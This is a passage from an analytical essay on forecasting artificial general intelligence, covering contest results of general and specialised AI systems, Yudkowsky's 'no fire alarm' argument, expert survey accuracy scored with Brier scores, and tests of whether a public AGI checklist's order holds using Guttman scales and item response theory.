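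The closest comparison with a general-purpose model comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a system it had prepared specially. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company's staff designed a complex procedure that grouped the many programs o1-ioi wrote and selected which ones to submit. The researchers later gave the same six problems to o3, a general-purpose model, without that procedure. It beat o1-ioi and passed the gold-medal threshold with 50 submissions. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a second, slow but simple program and comparing their answers. This partly replaced what people had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

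The comparison is imperfect because o3 was a newer model with more recent training data, and a specialised version of o3 might have done even better. But Goertzel and Wigmore's premise was about simpler systems, and in this case a general-purpose model beat a system whose designers had made it more complicated for one contest.

Olympiad mathematics shows the same change over three years:

| Contest | System | Type | Score out of 42 |
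|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Specialised | 28 |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | General-purpose, with extra mathematical training | 35 |
| IMO 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | General-purpose | 35 |
| IMO 2026 | Axiom Math's system | Specialised | 42 |
| IMO 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI | General-purpose | 42 |

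In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for the specialised systems, which then took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later Gemini worked from the problems as the students saw them and finished within the contest's time limit. This version was not purely general, because DeepMind had also trained it on theorem-proving, supplied it with a collection of good solutions and given it general hints about olympiad problems. Brown described OpenAI's model as a general reasoning model that was not built for the IMO.

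Publicly available general-purpose models did much worse in 2025. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that none of those tested scored more than 13, when a bronze medal required 19. That gap closed within a year. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese company RedNote submitted dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family, to the 2026 contest, where it scored a perfect 42.

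The 2026 results in the table come from Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who gave that year's problems to four systems. All four solved every problem, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). AxiomProver, made by the mathematics specialist Axiom Math, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest for university students, eight of them before the contest ended, according to Zhao's *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (2026). Because every system got the maximum score, the IMO can no longer show which type is better, but the narrow system has clearly lost its advantage there.

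Developers still specialise their models, but they now start from general-purpose ones. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how researchers trained language models on a large collection of contest problems and example reasoning, and rewarded them for programs that ran correctly. The system also revised its answers repeatedly during the contest. Because it was built on a general-purpose model, victories by this kind of specialist would not support the idea that a much simpler narrow system always wins.

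Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that language models are not unfinished AGIs but narrow systems with an unusually wide range. That would save the hypothesis but make it untestable until somebody builds an AGI another way. If language models do count as unfinished AGIs, they can do far more than the hypothesis predicts for a system with six or seven of the ten components. But they might already have nine of the ten, and then synergy could be real and AGI could be close.

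Mathematics and programming suit general-purpose models because both offer plenty of training data and answers that a computer can check. But in the two 2026 robotics studies, OpenAI's Astra also outperformed models built for handling objects. The prediction that narrow systems would always win has failed, at least in its general form.

### No fire alarm

Even if milestones are informative, people may never agree on how to interpret them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) illustrates this with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody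 reported the smoke.

Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, concludes that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He predicts that no event before AGI itself will have this effect, because people can always argue that a milestone was easier than it had seemed.

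Early steps sometimes do reveal little about later ones. In his view, Deep Blue's win over Kasparov mostly showed that a computer could play excellent chess without methods that carry over to other tasks. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, used relatively general methods, so its success made him expect existing techniques to go further than he had thought. He could not say how many years usually separate a Go champion from AGI, because there is only one history of AI to draw on.

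Yudkowsky's prediction about agreement has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an IMO gold medal as a typical candidate for an alarm, if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. But a forecaster doesn't need everyone to agree, and Yudkowsky changed his own estimates after AlphaGo without waiting for others. The lack of agreement matters more for governments and companies that plan to wait for an obvious sign before acting.

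In the essay, Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that even experts can rarely predict the timing of a major development more than a year or two ahead. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later, he supervised the first one. Yudkowsky chose these examples to make his point, and both are of developments that came earlier than expected. Mitchell gives examples of the opposite error, such as Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would do any human job within twenty years, and car companies' promises of self-driving cars by 2020. Together, these examples suggest that experts make large mistakes in both directions.

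One reason is that people judge how hard future work will be by how hard it would be with current tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it took before one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

He also describes a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months a system did much better on Winograd schemas than earlier ones had, although it still scored below 80%. Yudkowsky complained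 that people who could say so little about two years had no basis for their confidence about several decades. The same question is a good test for anyone who puts dates on a staged list.

### Unsolved problems in basic science

Some critics identify the missing steps more precisely. They argue that AGI depends on solving several problems of basic research, and that nobody can schedule a scientific discovery. Some add that language models have made no progress on these problems. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 contradicts that for most of the usual examples:

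- Hierarchical planning, which means dividing a long task into smaller ones and dividing those again: AI systems now complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some planning of this kind.
- Generalisation, or coping with situations unlike those in the training data: GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is clear progress.
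- Data efficiency, or learning from few examples: the same result shows that a model can learn a new game from little experience. Training the model in the first place still takes vastly more text than any person reads.
- Learning from video and other recordings of the physical world: Figure's household robots did far better when their model had first learned from recordings of human behaviour.
- Continual learning, or continuing to learn after release: some systems now keep notes and reusable code in files. This works for a game, but it is less clear that notes can replace the experience a person gains over years in a job.
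- Reliability: household robots still fail too often to work unsupervised, and GPT-5's results varied even among tasks of similar length.

Continual learning and reliability seem the furthest from a solution, but progress on reliability is easier for a forecaster to follow. Reliability is a rate, so it can improve gradually and show a trend. Suppose a job has 50 steps, an error in any one of them ruins the result, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job about 61% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). At 99.9% per step, it completes about 95%. Engineers can measure how fast the error rate is falling, even if they don't know what will reduce it next. Continual learning might require an idea that nobody has had, in which case there would be no such trend.

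The progress so far doesn't refute the claim that discoveries are unpredictable, since few people would have guessed in May 2025 how soon models would master ARC-AGI-2. But unpredictability is a poor reason to think that AGI must be far away. Some critics say both that nobody can predict when the missing discoveries will be made and that AGI is very unlikely within ten years. The second claim requires an estimate of how likely the discoveries are in that time, which they say nobody can make.

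### Hard steps and unpredictable steps

A list can still help forecast progress when one of its steps is very hard. If an AI editor needed a million hours of recorded editing before it could do the whole job, and companies recorded 50,000 hours a year, the last step would be 20 years away. A forecaster could measure progress toward it every year.

Unpredictability is a bigger problem for forecasters. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay describes someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. On average this takes 20 rolls, and after any number of failures the expected wait is still 20 more. Even just before the successful roll, a forecaster who knows everything about the die has no reason to expect it. Yet the wait may well be short, because the chance of rolling a 1 within 14 rolls is slightly better than even.

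Early milestones can still help a forecaster estimate the rate of progress, even if their timing is random. Suppose each roll of 1 is a milestone, and the forecaster thinks the die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 200. If three 1s appear in the first 30 rolls, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 287 to 1 that the die has 20 sides. The forecaster still can't predict the next roll, but now expects to wait about 21 rolls for the next milestone, compared with 110 at the start (the average of 20 and 200).

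Early steps on a staged list don't help forecast a later one if its timing has no connection with theirs. In machine translation, for example, progress with dictionaries in 1955 had no bearing on when neural networks would arrive. The objection is weaker for steps that the same general-purpose models keep reaching, as they have in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games, but it may still apply to continual learning.

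Forecasters should therefore record how an AI system reached each milestone as well as when. Deep Blue and a language model could both meet the condition "beats the world chess champion", but only the language model's win would be much evidence about the rest of the list.

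## Expert surveys that put dates on lists of tasks

The most direct way to turn a list of tasks into a forecast is to ask experts when AI will be able to do each one. Researchers have done this since at least 2009, and enough time has passed to compare many of the answers with what happened.

### Four milestones in 2009

In March 2009, seven months before the roadmap workshop, Ben Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. All but four were doing AI research. They gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader (aged eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing human level. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*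 (2014). People who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than most.

The respondents agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) say they were surprised by how little agreement there was about the order. A person learns to pass third-grade tests first, holds an adult conversation later and does Nobel-quality science last, if ever. But one respondent expected Nobel-quality science before the Turing test, because a machine that clever would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass as a person. Another agreed, saying the Turing test needed the same intelligence plus a lot of faked irrationality and emotion. A third thought machines might pass the school test first, since better language processing could be enough without anyone building a machine as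 intelligent as a child. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports strong disagreement about both timing and order.

AI seems to have followed the child's order. By 2023 it could write high-school history essays that would earn high marks, so a third-grade exam was presumably already within reach. By 2025, chatbots told to play a particular character could fool most judges in five-minute text conversations. (When respondents asked, the organisers had encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, which is harder to game.) In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation of the result could take several years.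 A correct solution would be Nobel-standard work, although mathematics has no Nobel prize. AI is not yet superhuman across the board. None of the four milestones needs a body, so Moravec's paradox could not have changed the order.

The respondents were less perceptive about money. They thought that an extra $100 billion a year would bring the dates forward only a few years, and several feared it would slow the field down, because they thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. The later history of language models suggests that funding mattered more than they expected. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* quotes a forecaster who concluded in 2022 that Google could now turn its funds into smarter AI "in an almost fully automatic manner".

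### Thirty-two tasks in 2016

The research group AI Impacts ran much larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the first, 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave dates for 32 tasks. The wording was fairly exact. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), for instance, defines the laundry task as folding clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

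By 2023 the survey had grown to 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks. The seven new tasks included wiring a house and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. Each person dated only four tasks, so each task got about 250 estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

The table compares some of the median dates with the year AI did each task. The years up to June 2023 come from Alexander, who graded the list that month. The two mathematical entries are based on later results, including AxiomProver's perfect score on the 2025 Putnam problems.

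| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
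| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Apparently not yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, at least for the proofs |

### Levermore's scoring

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities was. For *n* forecasts it is

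Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens adds 0.01 to the sum, and one who gives it 10% adds 0.81. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, while random guesses between 0% and 100% score 0.33 on average.

By February 2023, Levermore judged, AI had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. He then moved all their dates to see whether a more cautious or a bolder panel would have done better:

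| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 (0.27 in his detailed results) |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

So the experts had judged the overall pace well, but it is less clear how much they knew about individual tasks. The shuffled dates scored much worse, which suggests that the experts knew something, but Levermore shuffled them only once. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored about 0.22, hardly worse than the experts. Levermore's method was crude, and he estimates that his shortcuts made the experts' score 5 to 10% worse. For example, if the median expert gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance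 within ten, he counted it as 10% for the whole period.

About 70% of the total error comes from six tasks that Levermore's method gave a 10% chance and that AI went on to do. Most of them involve language or code, such as transcribing noisy speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. The method also gave even odds to StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry, none of which AI had done. The experts had expected slower progress on language and faster progress on games and robotics than actually occurred, and these mistakes nearly cancelled out in the total number of tasks done.

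Levermore warns that accuracy on these questions may not carry over to longer-term ones, and he found no evidence either way. This is a serious limitation for forecasting AGI, because the same panel expected human-level AI to be decades away. A good record over five years is evidence that the panel understood the methods of 2016, but it is weaker evidence that the panel could date tasks that depend on methods nobody had yet invented.

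### The same questions six years later

AI Impacts asked a new panel about the same 32 tasks in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count in June 2023, AI had achieved nine of the tasks earlier than the panel's median date and none later. The experts had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

Some of those tasks were already complete when the survey went out. The panel expected an AI to beat poker champions in 2027, but Pluribus had done so in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question, since it asked about something that had already happened. That explanation doesn't apply to the five tasks that ChatGPT completed. The panel had placed them between four and ten years away, but ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed.

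Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right, such as six for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, instead of working out a date. If they would choose the same number in any year, their dates should have slipped by six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If they had a fixed date in mind and had learned nothing new, the dates shouldn't have moved. The median task slipped by three years, halfway between the two. On this account the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because "about six years" happened to be right for several tasks in 2016 and wrong in 2022.

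The panels also differed, since only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had answered before. But the researchers chose both groups in the same way, so it's hard to attribute the change to the sample alone.

The 2022 panel did little better at predicting the order in which AI would complete the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted order and the actual one. The panel expected Angry Birds to come first. This correlation is a rough measure, because too few tasks have been completed for a proper statistical test.

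A full rescoring of the 2016 survey would now be worthwhile, because the median date has passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, but nobody appears to have published one. The other four tasks are writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list (2046), translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document (2036), and the two mathematical tasks.

### Every task and every job

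The last items on the AI Impacts list are the two versions of human-level AI, one for every task and one for every occupation. The 2023 survey dated the first at 2047 and the second at 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was even larger in 2016 (2061 and 2138) and in 2022 (2060 and 2164), so it isn't a fluke of one sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the gap surprising and offers no firm explanation.

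Sarma and colleagues read the later date as a forecast of economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have thought of it that way, but both versions of the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The earlier questions are a more likely cause. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, respondents had to give dates for four specific jobs (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher) and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This made them think about the hardest cases. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so AI researchers tended to name work much like their own. Mathematics and programming have since become two of the things AI does best.

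The individual answers are inconsistent as well. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but they expected machines to replace surgeons and AI researchers later than that, even though operating on patients and doing AI research are tasks. Because the disagreement appears even for single jobs, it can't come only from the word "all". Perhaps respondents think of a job as more than its tasks, because somebody has to decide what to do next and take responsibility for the result. But they also dated one pure task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem, after 2047. Different people answered the different questions, and probably few had a worked-out view, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

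Even the form of the question made a large difference. Half of the respondents gave the year in which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The others gave the probability for fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions about tasks and jobs and reporting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. That range is a more honest summary than either single date, although averaging the conflicting answers doesn't resolve the conflict.

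The respondents' end dates were only loosely connected to their dates for the steps, which is more troubling for a staged list. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for the average task moved one year closer, while the date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer and the date for machines that can do every job moved 48. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved further away by 2023, but the date for machines that can do every task had moved closer. If the experts were using progress on the tasks to estimate the end dates, the two sets of dates should usually have moved in the same direction.

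The survey also used past progress to project when areas of AI would reach human level. Researchers said how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. At a constant speed, an area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every job. But the method assumes a constant speed, and most respondents thought their area had sped up. It also projects each area separately, and nobody knows how many of them AI has to master before it can do everything.

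### Forecasts of the 2025 benchmarks

More recent surveys mostly ask people to forecast benchmark scores, which are easier to check than whether an AI does a task "as well as a typical human". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the respondents answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, so only some knew about OpenAI's o3 model.

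| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

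These are good forecasts, especially for FrontierMath, where the score rose twentyfold. But the forecasters were not typical. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that could do every task by 2030. They did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

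Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group made bolder forecasts about the benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's date for AGI to the other's (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio was close to 1). Epoch AI points out that some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast as everyone else does, but disagree with the others about whether high scores bring AGI any closer.

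### Panels that fell behind

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, four or five years earlier than the median expert had expected, although the section had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

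In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when they expected AGI itself. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The milestone counts as reached once more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

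Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving is later. A 50% chance overall corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put 75% at 2065, so they would reach 62.5% somewhere in the late 2050s.

The panel also predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach on software tasks by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey opening and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly the level the panel had expected after eight months.

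This doesn't show that 2050 is wrong, because a panellist could accept all these results and still think that the last few occupations will take decades. But the panel's record on the early steps doesn't support that date either.

Todd reviewed 18 months of such forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had been too slow. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When a company leader said that something would happen in six months, it generally took between six and 18. (The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also did well, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the speed it described.)

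Todd included his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the institute's panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames his error partly on misreading the scores. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 4% in the first half-year and from 32% to 64% in the fifth. The growth rate is the same throughout, but the early change looks trivial and the later one looks like a breakthrough.

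Todd also thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. This is the first-step argument applied to mathematics, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. The gap turned out to be narrow, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

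### Whether harder tasks brought larger errors

The largest errors in these surveys were on the hardest tasks, and all of them were forecasts that were too late. On the tasks it expected within a decade, the 2016 panel was wrong by a few years, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. It was about 25 years too late on the Putnam contest and 40 on publishable theorems. The 2024 panel was 28 years too late on a long-standing open problem.

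Part of this pattern is unavoidable. If experts date a task to 2066, nobody can find out before then that they were too optimistic, so any large error visible in 2026 must involve a task that came early. A fairer check is to compare how many of the distant tasks AI can now do with how many the experts expected by now. The 2016 panel dated four tasks later than 2026 and gave each at most a 10% chance of being feasible by that year. AI can now do two of them, if the theorems count. If the four tasks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of two or more successes would be about 5%. But both successes are in mathematics, where the same general-purpose models improved at everything together, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

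A task's subject seems to matter more than how hard people find it. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (January 2026), for example, describes an easier task in each of five fields, which the author gave AI an 80% chance of doing that year, and a harder one with a 20% chance. By August, AI had done the easier mathematical task, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and had arguably done the harder one, writing a paper fit for a top journal. In logistics, it was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party, and a wedding for 100 guests was far out of reach. Video was roughly on schedule and games were somewhat ahead. Overall, progress was 30 to 50% faster than the author had expected.

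The author did not automatically raise the probability of the most extreme outcomes in response. One reason was that the ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Every survey has this problem, because respondents can't predict when AI will do a task, and judges can't tell whether it has, unless the task is described clearly. AI will therefore tend to finish such a list before it can do the vaguer work that makes up most jobs.

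## A public checklist kept since 2022, and how to test whether its order holds

The experts at AGI-09 disagreed about the order in which AI would reach its milestones, and few lists record the actual order. One that does is "Road to AGI", which the programmer Manuel Araoz started in 2022 and last updated in November 2026. It has 82 tasks in ten themed groups, such as games, art and social skills, and he meant each group to get harder from top to bottom. He has ticked off 28 tasks, giving the year and the system or developer responsible for each.

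The list is personal and informal. Araoz describes it as a conversation starter and asks readers to email him if they dislike the order, and one item is a robot that can bear a human child. The list is useful to forecasters because completed items are ticked off with dates, so anyone can compare the order he chose with what happened.

### Guttman scales

A list like this aims to be a Guttman scale, which the sociologist Louis Guttman described in the 1940s. On such a scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one. School arithmetic comes close, since nearly everyone who can do long division can also multiply and add. Ten pass-or-fail items have 1,024 possible patterns of results, but a perfect Guttman scale allows only 11 of them, one for each score from 0 to 10, so you can tell from a person's score exactly which items they passed.

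Araoz's list tracks what the whole field of AI has achieved. If a group of tasks on the list formed a Guttman scale, the completed tasks in that group would all come before the uncompleted ones at any date. Only a few of his tasks are certain to be completed in order, such as the four values for an AI-made cryptocurrency, which rise from $1 million to $1 billion.

### Counting the pairs

A simple way to test the order is to check, for every pair of tasks in a group, whether AI reached the one listed first before the other. Tasks that AI hasn't reached count as the latest, because if AI does reach them, it will be after the dates already on the list. The test leaves out pairs that AI reached in the same year and pairs in which it has reached neither task. On average, a random order would be right for half of the remaining pairs.

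The art group shows how this works. Its seven tasks, in Araoz's order, are:

1. An AI picture sells for more than $100,000 (2021).
2. An AI picture wins a fairly big competition (2022).
3. An AI band passes a million monthly listeners (2025).
4. A respectable museum displays an AI-built sculpture (not reached).
5. An AI or robot jams skilfully with one live musician (2009).
6. It jams with a group (not reached).
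7. It jams with a group on jazz standards (not reached).

Seven tasks make 21 pairs. In three of those pairs, neither task has been reached, which leaves 18 to check. The robot musician is fifth on the list but was reached first, so it is out of order with all four tasks above it. The other 14 pairs are in order.

The same count for every group with at least one tick gives these results:

| Group | Tasks ticked | Pairs in the listed order | Same, counting only pairs with two ticks |
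|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 9 of 10 | 44 of 44 | 35 of 35 |
| Digital work | 4 of 9 | 24 of 25 | 5 of 5 |
| Physical skills | 2 of 10 | 15 of 17 | 0 of 1 |
| Art | 4 of 7 | 14 of 18 | 3 of 6 |
| Social skills | 6 of 8 | 17 of 25 | 7 of 13 |
| Friendship and childcare | 2 of 9 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 1 |
| Meta-intelligence (curiosity, new ideas, self-repair) | 1 of 8 | 4 of 7 | No pairs |

The perfect score for games proves little, because AI had already won at seven of the ten games, from tic-tac-toe to poker, before Araoz wrote the list. Those seven form 20 pairs with each other (excluding StarCraft and poker, which share a year) and 21 with the three games AI had yet to win. He could get all 41 right by listing those seven first, in the order AI won them. Only the three pairs among Diplomacy, drone racing and car racing could have been real predictions.

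The art and social groups are a better test, but they are small enough for luck to matter. In random order, the seven art tasks would score 14 or more about 8% of the time, and the eight social tasks would score 17 or more about 16% of the time.

Even these results overstate how well the list's order holds. In an August 2026 update, Araoz ticked the tasks that had a public result, moved a few items so that difficulty would increase within each group, and added the whole digital group. He already knew which tasks AI had done, and moving a finished task above an unfinished one puts that pair in order whatever the reason for the move. Among pairs where AI has done both tasks, the groups other than games have 15 of 26 in order. Without the digital group, they have 10 of 21, which is no better than chance. A fair test would use the order from 2022 and only the tasks that AI had not done by then.

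### Doubtful ticks

Araoz prefers milestones that are fun and motivating to ones that are precisely defined. This makes sense for a list meant to inspire young researchers, but it makes the data unreliable. In November 2022, for instance, he marked a robot haircut as done that he dates to 2020, so a robot had already done the task when he listed it.

Other ticks depend on a generous reading. The picture that sold for more than $100,000 came from the Chromie Squiggle series, which a short program draws by fixed rules, and few people would call that AI. A portrait made with a neural network had sold for $432,500 in 2018, though, so the milestone has still been met. The tick for winning people's empathy by being cute is based on Paro, a Japanese robot seal from 2004, but an ordinary soft toy might also meet that criterion. Some unticked items are just as doubtful. For example, Araoz has not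 ticked explaining a solution to a child, which chatbots readily do when asked.

The score depends on a few such judgements. All 12 errors in the art and social groups involve three ticks, each for a narrow system: the robot musician, the robot seal and a machine that trains dogs to sit. If Araoz decided the musician's playing was not skilful enough and removed its tick, the art group would go from 14 of 18 to 15 of 15.

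A program can meet the wording of a loose milestone without having the ability that the milestone was supposed to show. In 1984, a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, aphorisms and poems credited to a program named Racter. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes Racter as simple, special-purpose software with none of the intellectual strengths that authors normally need, and says a publisher would probably not have accepted the book from a human author. The essay calls this kind of result a "degenerate solution".

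If Araoz had put "AI writes a published book" at the end of his games group, Racter's 1984 book would have put that task out of order with every task above it except tic-tac-toe, and the group's perfect score would have fallen to 45 of 54. His actual list requires a novel from a major publisher, and Racter's book fails to qualify only because it is a collection of short pieces.

*Toward Better AI Milestones* recommends using real work instead of stand-ins such as exams, and excluding results that people value only because a machine produced them. For scientific discoveries, it also excludes narrow systems. But measures of real work can be flawed too. One that the essay proposes is the share of open requests on public software projects that AI can resolve. As AI improves, developers will use it to clear the easy requests, leaving open only those it can't handle, so the score will stay near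 zero. The essay identifies only two of its proposed milestones that avoid every flaw: excelling at the Putnam contest and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

### Item response theory

Guttman's rule is also too strict for real test-takers, who sometimes fail easy questions and pass hard ones. Item response theory, which educational researchers developed for exams, replaces the rule with a probability. In the version that Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applied to AI, the chance that a model passes a task is

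p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time. If *a* is 10, it passes more than 99.99% of the time. As *a* grows, the curve turns into a step and the formula becomes Guttman's rule.

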